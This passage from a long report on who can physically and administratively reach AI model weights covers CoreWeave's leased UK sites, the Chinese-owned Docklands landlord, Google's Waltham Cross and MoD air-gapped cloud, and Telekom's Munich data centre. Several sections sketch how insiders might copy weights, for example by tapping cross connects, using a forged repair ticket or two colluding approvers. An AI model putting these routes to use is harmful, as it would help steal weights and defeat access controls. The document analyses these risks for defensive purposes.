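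If the cooling fails, the landlord's engineers have to get to the pipes, and under terms like Defra's they can enter without waiting for the customer's permission. CoreWeave's technicians might then watch them work. This could become more common as chips get hotter. Some of Nvidia's newer systems, including its densest Grace Blackwell racks, need liquid cooling that runs right up to the processors, so work on the cooling takes place much closer to the servers than in a hall cooled only by air.

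### Shared campuses and single-tenant buildings

Defra's eight racks and CoreWeave's hall may not be in the same building, but they are on a shared campus, where other customers' employees, contractors and visitors use the same gates, lifts and loading bays. These people have legitimate reasons to be there, so a guard can't treat an unfamiliar face as suspicious. Each customer's security therefore depends on the door to its own hall or cage, and on how promptly each company cancels the passes of people who leave.

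The Defra contract also describes the customer's position as a licence, not a tenancy. In English law a tenant normally has possession of the space and can exclude everyone, including the landlord, except where the lease allows entry. A licensee only has permission to be there, and so has a weaker claim to control the room. It isn't clear whether CoreWeave has a licence or a lease at Docklands or Crawley.

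A company that rents a whole building shares it with no other tenants, so everyone inside should be working for the company, the landlord or one of their contractors. The company also has more bargaining power over the landlord's access. *Data Center Lease Considerations*, a guide by the US law firm Morgan Lewis, treats landlords and their agents as people a data-centre lease should restrict, in its clauses on maintenance, construction and signs as well as entry. The guide also notes that tenants often want to keep their identity secret.

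The American lease, for a building with six data halls, sets conditions for an acceptable new landlord or owner. They must not be a competitor of CoreWeave or under sanctions, must have enough money, and must have or hire an operator with similar experience, including of liquid cooling. CoreWeave evidently cares who its landlord is, but whether it secured similar terms in Britain is unknown. Such terms would matter most at Docklands, where it moved into a campus that already had an owner and other customers.

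Under the American lease, the landlord still runs the guards, keycards and cameras even when the tenant rents a whole building. The building may also hold other companies' machines, because the lease lets CoreWeave's customers install their own equipment in the space it rents. A developer worried about sharing the building with other companies would have to ask CoreWeave as well as the landlord.

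CoreWeave can do without a landlord only by owning the building. Its chief executive told shareholders in the company's annual report that it is increasingly "building from the ground up in order to control our physical and financial inputs". Cost is probably a large part of the reason, but some customers would likely also prefer to deal with one company instead of two.

### What exists in Lanarkshire

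Lanarkshire may come closest to the single-tenant arrangement. CoreWeave announced its plans with DataVita in September 2025, and in January 2026 the government made the area an AI Growth Zone, with help on planning and power. UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026) describes a 9,000-acre site with up to 500 megawatts of computing and £8.2 billion of private investment. Almost all of that is still planned, and the financing announced in August covers two buildings.

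DataVita has operated the DV1 data centre since 2016 and bought it in 2021, according to Baxtel's *DataVita Secures £300m Debt Facility for North Lanarkshire Data Center Expansion*. The £300m debt facility pays for an extension to DV1 and a new building, DV3. In August, DataVita's managing director described the work as well advanced but did not say which would be finished first. CoreWeave's new capacity was therefore still under construction and had no servers to access.

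CoreWeave has a 15-year lease on the full capacity of DV1 and DV3. For DV3 that probably means the whole building, but DV1 is less clear. DataVita's customers include central government, local authorities and universities, and some of them may well have had machines in DV1 for years. If so, either they are moving out or "full capacity" means the capacity of the extension. In the second case, DV1 would be a shared site like Docklands, with public-sector technicians coming and going next to CoreWeave's halls.

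The National Wealth Fund, a government-owned investor, expects the two developments to create about 100 permanent skilled jobs, but it has not broken these down by employer. A breakdown would show whether CoreWeave intends to have its own technicians on site at all hours or rely on DataVita. DataVita sells cloud services as well as space, so its staff should be able to work on servers.

### Whether the lenders could take over

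DataVita is borrowing about £300 million. ING, ABN AMRO and Santander are lending £252.5 million, and the National Wealth Fund guarantees 80 percent of that, so it would cover up to £202 million of the banks' losses if DataVita failed to repay. The Scottish National Investment Bank is lending £35 million and Siemens Financial Services is lending the rest, roughly £12 million if the total is close to £300 million. Neither of these loans is guaranteed.

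The announcements do not mention any right for the lenders or the fund to enter the buildings or take them over. This is weak evidence that no such right exists, because press releases about loans rarely discuss default. Banks that finance a building usually take security over it, or over the company that owns it. In Scotland, a lender with a standard security, the local form of mortgage, can sell the property or take possession after a default. Lenders to large projects often negotiate step-in rights, which let them appoint someone to run the project in the borrower's place. A guarantor that has paid the lenders may be able to take over some of their rights.

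The register of charges at Companies House, where British companies normally record security they have given over their assets, and the Land Register of Scotland would show whether the banks have a claim on DV1 and DV3. The filings might not contain the step-in terms.

If the lenders did take over, they would probably want CoreWeave to stay, because its payments under the 15-year contract are the obvious source of money to repay the loan. They would hire another data-centre company to run the building. That company would take over DataVita's control of the gate and whatever rights of entry DataVita had, but it would not get a login to CoreWeave's servers or a key to anybody's model. For a model developer, the practical effect would be that people it didn't know were choosing the guards. The more serious danger is a badly managed handover in which old passes keep working and nobody is sure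 who controls the doors.

The American lease includes terms for the landlord's mortgage lenders and a test for whether a new owner is acceptable. If CoreWeave has similar protection in Lanarkshire, a lender could transfer the building only to an acceptable owner.

### Lease terms that remain unknown

CoreWeave also rents its newer Nordic sites. In Stockholm it rents from Conapto, and the first capacity is already live at the Stockholm 4 South campus, according to Telecompaper. In Denmark its 2026 site belongs to atNorth, another data-centre company. The same questions about guards, emergency entry and remote hands apply in both countries, under different national laws.

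The companies have announced only the broad outline of each deal for the British sites. A developer considering putting model weights there could ask CoreWeave for the undisclosed terms under a confidentiality agreement.

| Site | Announced | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Crawley | Landlord, opening date and chips | Length of the contract; whether CoreWeave has a unit to itself; Digital Realty's rights of entry; any use of remote hands |
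| London Docklands | Landlord, campus, opening date and chips | Length of the contract; which building; whether it is a lease or a licence; how far the terms differ from Defra's |
| Lanarkshire | 15-year lease on the full capacity of DV1 and DV3 | Whether others remain in DV1; DataVita's rights of entry; the security standard; any limit on who may replace DataVita |

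## The Chinese ownership of CoreWeave's Docklands landlord

Jiangsu Shagang Group, a Chinese steel company, controls Global Switch, which rents CoreWeave its space in London's Docklands. CoreWeave's chips were still on the campus in January 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm that advises Global Switch. Critics fear that the Chinese government could use Global Switch to access customers' data, and Australia moved its defence data out of the company's buildings because of that risk.

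The risk depends on what the owner could tell the landlord to do and whether an employee who obeyed would get anything useful, because the owner's nationality doesn't show that anyone can reach a server.

### How Shagang bought the company

In 2016 Global Switch belonged to Aldersgate Investments, a company of the British property investors David and Simon Reuben. Chinese investors bought all of it in four stages:

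| Date | Buyer | Stake | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Elegant Jubilee | 49% | £2.4 billion |
| 29 December 2017 | Elegant Jubilee | 2% | Unclear |
| July 2018 | Strategic IDC | 24.99% | Unclear |
| August 2019 | Tough Expert | 24.01% | £1.8 billion |

Global Switch's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2016* (2025) describes the first deal as giving Elegant Jubilee joint control with Aldersgate. The smallest purchase, an extra 2%, shifted control to Elegant Jubilee by giving it a majority. Data Center Dynamics (DCD) noted that this deal happened between Christmas and New Year, when few journalists were at work. A later DCD article put the cost of all four purchases at £6.3 billion, which would leave about £2.1 billion for the middle two.

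Shagang had a share in two investor groups, Elegant Jubilee and Strategic IDC, and owns all of Tough Expert. The last purchase therefore took Shagang's combined stake to 49.9% and made it the largest shareholder, according to Global Switch (2019).

### Who owns Global Switch now

The same three companies still held all the shares at the end of 2023. Global Switch's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2023* (2025) puts Shagang's combined stake at 51.8%, after some further purchases. Shagang held about 24 percentage points of that through Tough Expert and the other 28 through the two investor groups. The directors concluded that Shagang controlled Global Switch.

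The accounts don't name the investors who own the other 48.2%. During an attempt to sell Global Switch in 2022, Private Equity Insights' *EQT, KKR among bidders for $10bn Global Switch deal* named one of them as Avic Trust, part of the Chinese state-owned aerospace group AVIC. Elegant Jubilee has denied having any links to the Chinese state, which is hard to reconcile with Avic Trust's stake if Avic Trust invested through Elegant Jubilee. But trust companies often hold shares for clients, and Avic Trust may have sold its stake since.

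Global Switch's *Change to Board of Directors* (2025) announced that Shagang's chairman, Shen Bin, had joined the company's board. It also named him as the company's ultimate controlling party, whereas the 2023 accounts named Shen Wenrong.

The Companies House entries for two Global Switch subsidiaries do not mention its owner, Shagang, so a reader who checked only the register could easily take Global Switch for a British-owned company. Companies House's *Company Overview for GLOBAL SWITCH LIMITED (06238341)* showed in mid-2024 that this British subsidiary had reported having no registrable controlling person. Endole's *Global Switch Limited*, a copy of the filings, shows that the subsidiary withdrew that statement in May 2025 and named its parent, Global Switch Holdings. Companies House's *Company Overview for GLOBAL SWITCH ESTATES 2 LIMITED (04729738)* shows that another subsidiary, which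 owns and runs property in England, has named a newer company, Global Switch UK Holdings, as its controller since June 2025.

Shagang has wanted to sell Global Switch for years. A sale to the Swedish private equity firm EQT for about $8 billion including debt fell through in 2023, according to w.media's *Singapore’s SC Capital in bid to buy British data centre group* (2025). In April 2025 the Singaporean property investor SC Capital Partners was the only bidder, at $4 billion to $5 billion, according to DCD's *SC Capital Partners eyes Global Switch bid*. BeBeez later reported that SC Capital had lined up a loan of about $3 billion.

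No completed sale seems to have followed. In February 2026, Global Switch (2026) announced the retirement of its finance chief, David Doyle, and praised his work on the shareholders' sale plans, but the only sale it named was the Australian one. It planned to release its 2025 annual report in March 2026, and the ownership note in that report is the best place to check for a later change. Until there is evidence of a change, it is safest to assume that Shagang is still in control.

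### What Australia did

Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the government on foreign purchases, reviewed the 2016 deal. As a result, the Australian business had to run separately from the rest of Global Switch. The former owner kept legal ownership of it, while Global Switch received the economic benefit.

Much of the public account of this comes from *Global Switch*, by UK-China Transparency, a British campaign group that regards the takeover as a possible scandal. Its Australian material is second-hand. On the ring-fence, it quotes lawyers who worked on the later sale, and the company's accounts support what they say. The accounts list the Australian companies as subsidiaries of a business that Global Switch does not own but has to include in its figures, because the directors had decided that Global Switch controlled it in the accounting sense. The legal split therefore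 can't have been a complete barrier, and a lot must have depended on the detailed conditions.

The Australian Defence Department decided to leave anyway. It planned to be out by 2020 and set aside up to A$200 million for the move, but in February 2021 its systems were still there. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, defended the delay by pointing to Defence security staff on site at all hours, remote camera monitoring and regular audits. UK-China Transparency dates the end of the move to 2024. (DCD wrote in 2019 that the department had removed its data in 2017, which seems to confuse the decision with the move.)

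Global Switch completed the sale of its Australian business for A$2.12 billion in December 2024, according to its *Update on Capital Raising Activity* (2024). It is unclear whether the Australian government pushed for the sale. Price mattered to the seller. Shagang had earlier turned down bids of around A$2 billion, according to Infralogic's *Global Switch Australia data centre sale stalls again*, which an owner ordered to sell would probably have been less willing to do.

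Australia protected itself by separating the business from its new owner, putting its own guards in the building and eventually removing its data. The removal took about seven years from the decision, so a customer who becomes worried about a landlord can't count on leaving quickly.

### What is known about Britain

Britain has no comparable public conditions. When an MP asked about the 2016 deal, the prime minister, Theresa May, replied that Chinese investment would continue. Malcolm Rifkind, a former chair of Parliament's intelligence committee, said the government needed to be satisfied that there were no risks. UKCloud, a cloud company that served the public sector, raised the Australian approach with a parliamentary committee in March 2018, apparently without much effect. Defra awarded Global Switch a £586,000 contract in 2019, the year Shagang became the company's largest shareholder.

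The closest thing to a British safeguard is the Security Control Agreement, which Global Switch says it has had for many years. Shagang is a party to the contract, which restricts "unauthorised physical access to the data centre sites". Global Switch also says it follows guidance from the British government's adviser on protecting infrastructure. The agreement isn't public, so it is unclear who authorises access, who checks compliance, or whether the owner could change the terms.

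UK-China Transparency writes that there was no similar oversight in Britain. This slightly overstates the evidence, since the government could have imposed conditions privately. The group documented that Rackspace, an American cloud company with Ministry of Defence contracts, had servers in Global Switch's London buildings until at least December 2017. It has not shown that those servers held any defence data. Rackspace said it was moving customers after a review of its data centres.

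UK-China Transparency has much weaker evidence for its larger suspicion. In 2023 a former adviser to Boris Johnson hinted that Chinese intelligence had controlled a system used to transfer sensitive government data, but did not name a company. The group looked for companies that might fit and settled on Global Switch as a leading candidate. This is guesswork and shouldn't count for much when judging CoreWeave's site. The group is also careless in places. For example, it writes that Global Switch "was sold for £4.8 billion in 2016", when the buyers had paid £2.4 billion for 49%.

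### What the owner could order

Shagang can influence Global Switch through the board. After the 2019 purchase, four of the six directors came from the investors' side. Three represented Shagang, and the fourth was Li Qiang, who had formed Elegant Jubilee. A board can replace the chief executive, cut the security budget or choose a different maintenance contractor. It can't lawfully order a guard to help steal a customer's property, and a British manager who received such an order would have good reasons to refuse and report it.

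A hostile owner would be more likely to act covertly, for instance by getting a particular person hired as a technician. The London managers might never know that the owner was behind the candidate's recommendation. Outsiders can also plant or bribe an employee, but it's easier for someone who can influence recruitment and contracts.

Shagang is also a customer of Global Switch through a subsidiary, Huanbang, which rents 15 megawatts of capacity in the Hong Kong data centre. Global Switch recorded £28.4 million of revenue from Huanbang in 2023. If a Shagang company rented space in Docklands, its staff would get passes to the building for ordinary business reasons. There is no sign that one does, and such a pass should not give access to CoreWeave's space.

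### What the landlord's staff could reach

Global Switch usually replies that it is a property company, sells no IT services, and has no access to customers' computers or data. In 2019 it added that customers' cages "cannot be accessed by Global Switch or its investors".

This is right about logins, because buying the landlord doesn't give anyone a login. But the claim about cages is too strong, given the rights of entry in the Defra contract. Global Switch's accounts also list cleaning, managing access and installing cross connects among its extra services. Cross connects are the cables that link one customer's equipment to another's or to a telecoms network, so the landlord's technicians may handle lines that carry customers' data.

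A technician who tapped one of these cables could copy the traffic, possibly including model weights on their way into the building. CoreWeave or the model developer would very likely have encrypted the transfer, making the copy useless without the key. The data on a stolen drive would very likely be encrypted too. Reading the weights from a running server would be far harder than tapping a cable or stealing a drive, because the technician would have to get into the machine without shutting it down.

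Global Switch's guards offer CoreWeave little protection against Global Switch itself. CoreWeave's own locks and cameras are more useful, provided that CoreWeave controls the keys and that its own staff, rather than Global Switch's control room, monitor the cameras. The Australian Defence Department dealt with this problem by posting its own security staff, but it is unclear whether CoreWeave has anyone permanently in Docklands.

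### What CoreWeave would notice

If someone unplugged a server or pulled out a drive, CoreWeave would probably notice very quickly because its monitoring software would report the fault. But a cooling failure at the same time could seem to explain the fault, since it brings in the landlord's engineers and may cause errors on many machines at once.

Other kinds of access are easier to miss. Photographing the equipment leaves no trace on the servers, and tapping a cable may not either. Door records would help, but the landlord keeps them and could alter or delete them, so CoreWeave needs its own entry log, stored elsewhere, to catch a dishonest landlord.

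The simplest thing a hostile owner could do is shut down the hall by cutting its power, and encryption doesn't prevent that. The outage would be noticed and it would be obvious who was responsible, so a shutdown makes more sense as an act in a serious international crisis than as everyday spying.

Tim Anker, an industry commentator quoted by DCD, argued that the physical risks in a data centre exist under any owner and that misusing one would be "hugely self-defeating". This is a good argument in normal times, because Global Switch's customers would leave if they caught it stealing from them, and Shagang would lose much of the value of an investment it has been trying to sell. It is less convincing for a single theft of something extremely valuable, or for an owner who expects to lose the building anyway.

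Chinese ownership probably adds a modest risk of theft and a somewhat larger risk of disruption. The risk of theft would rise if CoreWeave left weights unencrypted on its drives or relied on Global Switch for all its cameras and door logs. There is no evidence that the hall holds a frontier model.

### Whether the British government could step in

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 allows the British government to review purchases of companies and assets, and to block them, attach conditions or order the buyer to sell. The Act took full effect on 4 January 2022 but covers deals completed since 12 November 2020. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker, to sell at least 86% of a factory in Newport that it had bought 16 months earlier.

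All four purchases in the table happened too early for ministers to review them under the Act. Ministers can intervene when somebody gains or increases control, but they can't review an existing owner simply because they have become more worried. Before 2022 they had to rely on the Enterprise Act 2002, which allowed them to intervene in certain larger mergers on national security grounds. There is no public record that they did so with Global Switch.

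Two later changes might count. The first is the rise in Shagang's combined stake from 49.9% to 51.8% at some point after August 2019, since the Act covers a move from half or less of a company's shares or votes to more than half. But the date is unclear, and Shagang holds part of its stake through groups that it may not control, so its legal position may not match the percentages. The second is the change of ultimate controller to Shen Bin. Ministers normally have six months to act after they learn of a deal, within an outer limit of five years. Global Switch announced Shen Bin's position in February 2025, so any chance to review that change has probably passed.

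The Act would apply much more easily to a new sale. It covers anyone whose stake rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%, whatever the buyer's nationality, so it would apply to SC Capital as well as to another Chinese company. Buyers need advance approval in 17 sensitive sectors, including data infrastructure. Whether Global Switch meets the legal definition of data infrastructure may depend on which public bodies use its buildings, but ministers can also call in deals for review outside the 17 sectors.

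Shagang might also sell only part of the London business. In December 2024 Global Switch hired UBS to look for co-investors in its Docklands campus. The creation of Global Switch UK Holdings fits such a plan, because outside investors could buy shares in that company without buying into the rest of the group. The Act can apply to reorganisations inside a group, so the government may already have reviewed the creation of this company. It publishes its final orders but doesn't normally name the deals it clears.

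If a co-investor bought more than 25% of the London business and Shagang kept the rest, ministers could review the purchase and attach conditions, such as requiring an independent company to manage the guards and keep the door logs. This may be their best chance to impose Australian-style conditions on the Docklands campus while Shagang still controls it.

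## Google's Waltham Cross data centre: one company at every layer

At Waltham Cross, Google owns the land and the building, runs the servers and develops Gemini, the model most likely to be on them. An engineer who wants to open a server, log into it or release a key needs permission only from others at Google.

Having one company at every layer removes most of the uncertainty about leases and rights of entry that surrounds CoreWeave's British sites. But nearly everything known about access comes from Google, which has published a lot about how it protects its data centres in general but almost nothing specific to Waltham Cross.

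### What Google built

Google bought the 33-acre site in October 2020 and put the investment at $1 billion when it announced that construction had begun (Google, 2024). In *Our $1 billion investment in a new UK data centre*, Weinstein (2024) promised computing capacity for users "in the UK and abroad", so a model hosted there could serve users in other countries. The data centre opened on 16 September 2025.

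The £5 billion figure is for Google's wider UK programme, including research and engineering. Google's web page for the site makes this less clear by showing "£5B" in large type as the "investment to date", though the text underneath explains that the data centre is only part of the programme.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates the data centre's capital cost at $3.3 billion and the power for its computing equipment at 88 megawatts in *Google Waltham Cross*, last updated in September 2026. Google's original $1 billion may not have included the chips, which could explain much of the gap.

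Epoch AI thinks the chips are Google's TPU v6e, with the combined computing power of about 124,000 Nvidia H100s. If so, Nvidia has no role in custody at the site, because Google designed both the chips and the servers around them. But Epoch AI based its estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment and which chips were available at the time, without inspecting the racks. It also calls its suggestion that Google DeepMind uses the site "speculative". ITPro's *Google opens doors on UK data center ahead of Trump visit* described the technical details as sparse at the opening, and Google doesn't seem to have added many since.

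### Getting into the building and the hall

Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security* describes six layers of physical security at its data centres, working inwards from the road:

1. Fencing and signs mark the edge of the property.
2. An anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, thermal cameras and guard patrols protect the outside of the building at all hours.
3. Everyone who enters passes several checkpoints, with ID badges and iris scans.
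4. Security staff watch the whole facility from a control room, day and night.
5. The data hall floor requires further authentication.
6. Staff destroy old storage devices in a separate locked room.

These are all physical controls, so they cover the building, the hall and the hardware, and leave logins and keys to other systems.

Google restricts entry to its data centres even for its own employees. Only about one percent of them ever visit one, according to a Google blog post. Some employees who work at a data centre never enter the hall, because Google admits only the technicians and engineers who need to be on that floor, ServeTheHome reported.

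None of these descriptions mentions Waltham Cross. Google's announcement of the opening covered jobs, energy, local charities and free heat for nearby homes, but not guards or locks. According to a Google Cloud text from June 2024, its security controls apply to all its data centres unless it specifies otherwise, so Waltham Cross very probably has them, although the site opened more than a year later. It is reasonable to expect an iris scanner at the door, but Google has not publicly confirmed one.

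Google also keeps some servers in data centres owned by other companies, where it adds its own biometric readers, cameras and metal detectors, separate from the landlord's. A Gemini request processed in Google's London region might therefore run in a rented building where the landlord controls entry to the site.

### Opening a server and discarding a drive

Google plans for attackers who may already have a legitimate reason to be in the hall. Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* covers the space between a person standing at a rack and the software running inside it. Google removes or disables exposed ports to stop people plugging in USB sticks, encrypts stored data, and locks some racks in alarmed enclosures.

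If a rack door alarm goes off and somebody opens a machine's case, Google's systems may treat the combination as an attack. They can then stop sensitive programs, wipe those programs' data, disconnect the rack from the network and move the work to other machines. A technician trying to read Gemini's weights from a running server would have very little time.

Google Cloud's conclusion that an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data" seems too strong, because the defence depends on the sensors working and the software recognising an attack. Google also doesn't install the locked enclosures everywhere, and it's unclear whether the AI racks at Waltham Cross have them. Ordinary repairs involve opening racks and cases, and Google's control-room employees check repair tickets and authorise the work. Somebody who got a false ticket approved might be able to disguise a theft as maintenance.

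Google also fits its servers with a security chip called Titan, which identifies genuine Google hardware. The chip and checks on the software that loads at startup are meant to keep altered machines from getting the credentials they need to join Google's network. If a technician secretly changed a server's basic software, the server should therefore no longer be able to fetch anything valuable.

Google is much more specific than CoreWeave about how it handles discarded drives. It tracks each drive by barcode from purchase to destruction. Before a retired drive can leave Google's custody, staff must wipe it in a process that includes two independent checks. If a drive fails this process, they shred it on site. Some wiped drives may therefore leave the building intact, but Google's stated procedures are still clearly stronger than CoreWeave's.

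### Guards, maintenance firms and suppliers

Google advertises its guard patrols but does not name the guards' employer. Large companies often hire guards from security contractors, and Google may well do so at Waltham Cross, but contract guards would have no logins to its systems.

Specialist firms probably service the generators, cooling and fire alarms too, as they do at most large buildings. More than 250 companies worked on the construction. Some of them presumably come back to maintain what they installed, and their employees know the layout. (Shell manages Google's British energy supply, which gives it no obvious reason to enter the halls.)

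Google designs its own server boards and security chips but buys components from other companies. If somebody tampered with a component in a factory, it would arrive at the data centre as part of an authorised delivery. Google vets these suppliers and works with them to check their parts, but outsiders can't tell how thorough the checks are.

Google Cloud's definition of insider risk covers contractors and business partners as well as current and former employees, so the company evidently doesn't regard everyone inside its systems and buildings as its own staff. But Google, unlike CoreWeave at its rented sites, chooses the firms that guard and maintain the building and can dismiss them.

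### How Google limits its own administrators

Google manages its servers centrally, so an engineer with enough permissions could probably reach the model weights from outside Britain. But Google checks that employees connect from a company-managed device and an expected location.

Google also tries to give engineers fewer reasons to log in. Automated systems do much of the routine work, and some debugging tools let an engineer investigate a fault without seeing sensitive data. Before a program runs on Google's servers, another system checks that it was built from reviewed source code. An employee who wrote a program to copy out the weights would have to get it past that review or bypass the check.

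Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* describes a control under which engineers need a justification and a second person's approval to access a live service. Google can log the access, and its security team looks for unusual patterns.

Google Cloud accepts that it may not be able to remove all standing access from its site reliability engineers, the staff who keep its services running, because they need to be able to fix problems. It promises two-person approval only for "certain sensitive actions". Copying Gemini's weights ought to be one of them, but Google Cloud doesn't list the actions. Two employees working together could defeat the rule, and so could one employee whose colleague approves requests without reading them.

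Google DeepMind (2025) pointed out that anyone with access to a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards. In April 2026 Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), its policy for severe risks from its most capable models. The new version raises the security standard for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter Frontier Risk, the standard starts from the second of RAND's five security levels and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The newsletter welcomes the change but complains that the framework still depends on Google's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

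### What a cloud customer can demand

Google Cloud sells or provides several controls over its own staff. Google Cloud's *Access Approval documentation* describes three that work together:

- Access Approval makes Google's staff get the customer's explicit consent before they look at its data.
- Access Transparency gives the customer a log of what Google's staff did with its data.
- Key Access Justifications is for customers who keep their encryption keys outside Google. Each request for a key comes with a reason.

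Google's staff mostly ask for access because the customer has opened a support ticket, according to Google Cloud. The log entries appear in near real time, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls*. Google's auditors monitor the same accesses, but the customer still has to trust Google to record every access.

These tools protect the customer's data but give the customer no control over Gemini's weights. Google Cloud defines customer data as data that customers or their users provide to Google through their accounts, which excludes the weights because Google made them.

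A British bank that uses Gemini to summarise loan applications can refuse a Google engineer's request to open them. It can also withhold its key so that Google can't decrypt the stored files, but Gemini would keep running for other customers. If an engineer copied Gemini's weights, the bank would not be asked to approve it and nothing would appear in the bank's log.

An AI company that rents servers from Google and loads its own model could be in a different position. Under the same definition, the weights it uploaded would apparently count as customer data, so the company could demand approvals and logs for access to them. Claude's case is less clear because Google sells access to it as a ready-made service. Who can approve access to its weights presumably depends on Google's contract with Anthropic.

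### Is one company safer than three?

Google's arrangement probably protects against ordinary theft better than CoreWeave's. No landlord's technician has a contractual right to enter in an emergency, and no other company provides a remote hands service. If something goes wrong, Google can compare the door records, the repair ticket and the server's logs without asking anyone else for them. Google also owns the weights, so it would bear much of the loss from a theft, which gives it a strong reason to prevent one.

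The disadvantage is that no independent company can refuse or report access to a model. If Google's management decided to copy a model from Waltham Cross to another country, or to let a particular person inspect it, the people who approved, carried out and recorded the decision would all work for Google. Its customers and the British government might never find out. Outside auditors check Google's procedures but don't normally approve individual logins.

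The rented sites, however, offer less independence than they may seem to. A landlord such as Digital Realty can't see who logs into CoreWeave's servers, so it couldn't block or report someone copying the weights remotely. The useful separation is between the cloud operator and a developer that keeps its own keys, but Google fills both roles at Waltham Cross.

With one company at every layer, Waltham Cross gives a thief fewer ways in, but its many safeguards don't protect against Google itself, or against a government putting pressure on Google, because Google controls them all.

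### The Ministry of Defence's disconnected cloud

Google doesn't always keep its technology in buildings it controls. On 12 September 2025, four days before Waltham Cross opened, Google Cloud (2025) announced a £400 million contract to provide a cloud for Britain's Ministry of Defence. The announcement doesn't place the ministry's system at Waltham Cross, and SC Media's *UK MoD strikes £400M cloud deal with Google* mentions only data centres in the UK.

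The system uses the "air-gapped" version of Google Distributed Cloud, which has no connection to the internet or to Google's own network. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google surveys the customer's site and designs the system. Outside manufacturers then deliver the racks of equipment, and somebody carries the software in on a portable drive and checks that nobody has altered the files. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*, a working system can be as small as four racks, and the hardware is industry-standard equipment rather than Google's custom machines. The defences that Google builds into its own servers may therefore be missing or take a different form.

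The UK government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened* says that the ministry's data will stay "under direct UK control" and that Google will recruit a dedicated team in Britain to manage the technology. The UK can control the data without administering the servers. Google offers some customers a system that a local partner operates, but the ministry seems to have chosen one that Google's own employees run from inside the country.

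Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes the usual division of work. An infrastructure operator sets up the hardware, installs updates and deals with faults. The customer's platform administrators decide what users and applications may do. If the ministry follows this pattern, Google's British team is the infrastructure operator and has more power, because it looks after the machines that everything else runs on. The ministry's column in the table below rests partly on the assumption that it does follow this pattern.

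| Layer | Waltham Cross | Ministry of Defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Google, possibly with contract guards | Whoever runs the unnamed UK sites, presumably the ministry or its contractor |
| Hall or cage | Google | Probably the same, with passes for Google's team |
| Hardware | Google, which decides when outside engineers may help | Google's British team, probably with help from the manufacturers |
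| Server administration | Google, possibly from abroad | Google's British team, with no link to Google's network |
| Keys and running model | Google | Google's team for any Gemini model; the ministry for its own users and data |

An engineer in California can't log into a system that has no outside connection, and Google says it cannot shut down the air-gapped version remotely (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs*). The ministry can presumably also refuse entry to Google's staff, which no customer using Waltham Cross can do. If it did so for long, nobody could repair or update the system unless the ministry had trained its own people.

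It is unclear whether Gemini is part of the ministry's system. In its announcement, Google Cloud says it looks forward to adding its "advanced AI and machine learning tools" but doesn't name a model. The *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* (April 2026 version) restrict the large generative models on Google Cloud's main AI platform to systems that Google operates, and the ministry's system appears to be one of these. Customers can send requests to such a model but may not download any part of it. So even if Gemini's weights were stored in a British military building, the ministry would have no right to a copy.

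Google also makes customers protect any of its models on hardware they control. Under the standard terms, which the ministry may have renegotiated, a customer has to:

- limit access to a reasonable number of people who need it to run the service
- keep the equipment in secured rooms, with surveillance and escorts for guests
- track who has custody of the machines and storage devices
- tell Google promptly about any breach
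- delete the models when the service ends.

This reverses the usual relationship, in which the customer worries about what the cloud company's staff might do.

Google backs the contract with technical protections. Nvidia promotes its confidential computing hardware as the technology that lets Gemini run in customers' own data centres. The most detailed account of how this works comes from Dave Driggers, the head of Cirrascale, an American cloud company that resells the system. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), he describes a Dell server with eight Nvidia chips that holds Gemini only in memory, so the model disappears when the power goes off. If somebody tampers with the protections, he says, the machine shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

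Driggers was selling the product, not describing the ministry's system. Loading a new version of Gemini requires a brief private connection to Google, or a replacement server for customers who can never connect. If there really is no stored copy, a power cut could leave such a customer waiting for a delivery. A military customer would probably insist on keeping an encrypted copy on site, and then it would matter a great deal who had the key.

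The standard terms let Google suspend a customer's use of its models immediately if the customer fails to protect the models. On an air-gapped system, Google couldn't do this remotely. Someone would have to switch the model off at the machine, and the ministry, or whoever guards the building for it, would decide whether to let them in.

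## Germany: Telekom's Munich data centre and SAP's Delos Cloud

Several companies share control of the Munich data centre, unlike Waltham Cross, where Google fills every role. German companies run the building and the servers, while Nvidia designed the chips and wrote much of the software that makes them useful. Deutsche Telekom sells computing time there as the Industrial AI Cloud, which it calls "sovereign".

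SAP, Germany's largest software company, uses the same word for a separate project. Its subsidiary Delos Cloud plans to use Microsoft technology to offer OpenAI's models to German public authorities. Delos may matter more for custody than the Munich data centre, because it could end up with a closed US frontier model on servers that a German company runs, and nobody has announced such a model in Munich.

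### The old bank data centre

The data centre under Munich's Tucherpark dates from 1991, and the bank HypoVereinsbank used it until June 2024. It covers 10,700 square metres on six basement floors, according to Commerz Real. Conversion work started in August 2025, and Telekom opened the site in February 2026 with nearly 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The first stage cost about €1 billion.

Polarise fits out its sites with what it calls AI Pods, each a small data centre inside the larger one. The German broadcaster DW counted 14 pods, 30 metres below ground, with 512 Nvidia chips in each (*Is this Germany's most advanced AI factory?* (2026)), or 7,168 in total. The rest of Telekom's 10,000 chips are probably RTX PRO cards, which suit graphics and simulation better than large language models. If each pod has its own lock, an engineer could service a pump outside it without getting near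 the servers, but it is unclear whether the pods lock or who holds the keys.

HypoVereinsbank's staff reached the data centre through a tunnel under the Eisbach stream, and Telekom's executives still used it at the opening. The owners are replacing the tunnel with an entrance above ground, with offices and a driveway for trucks. A basement with so few entrances should be easy to guard, but engineers will have regular reasons to visit. They will look after the pipes, because the stream cools the data centre and Telekom plans to heat neighbouring buildings with the data centre's waste heat.

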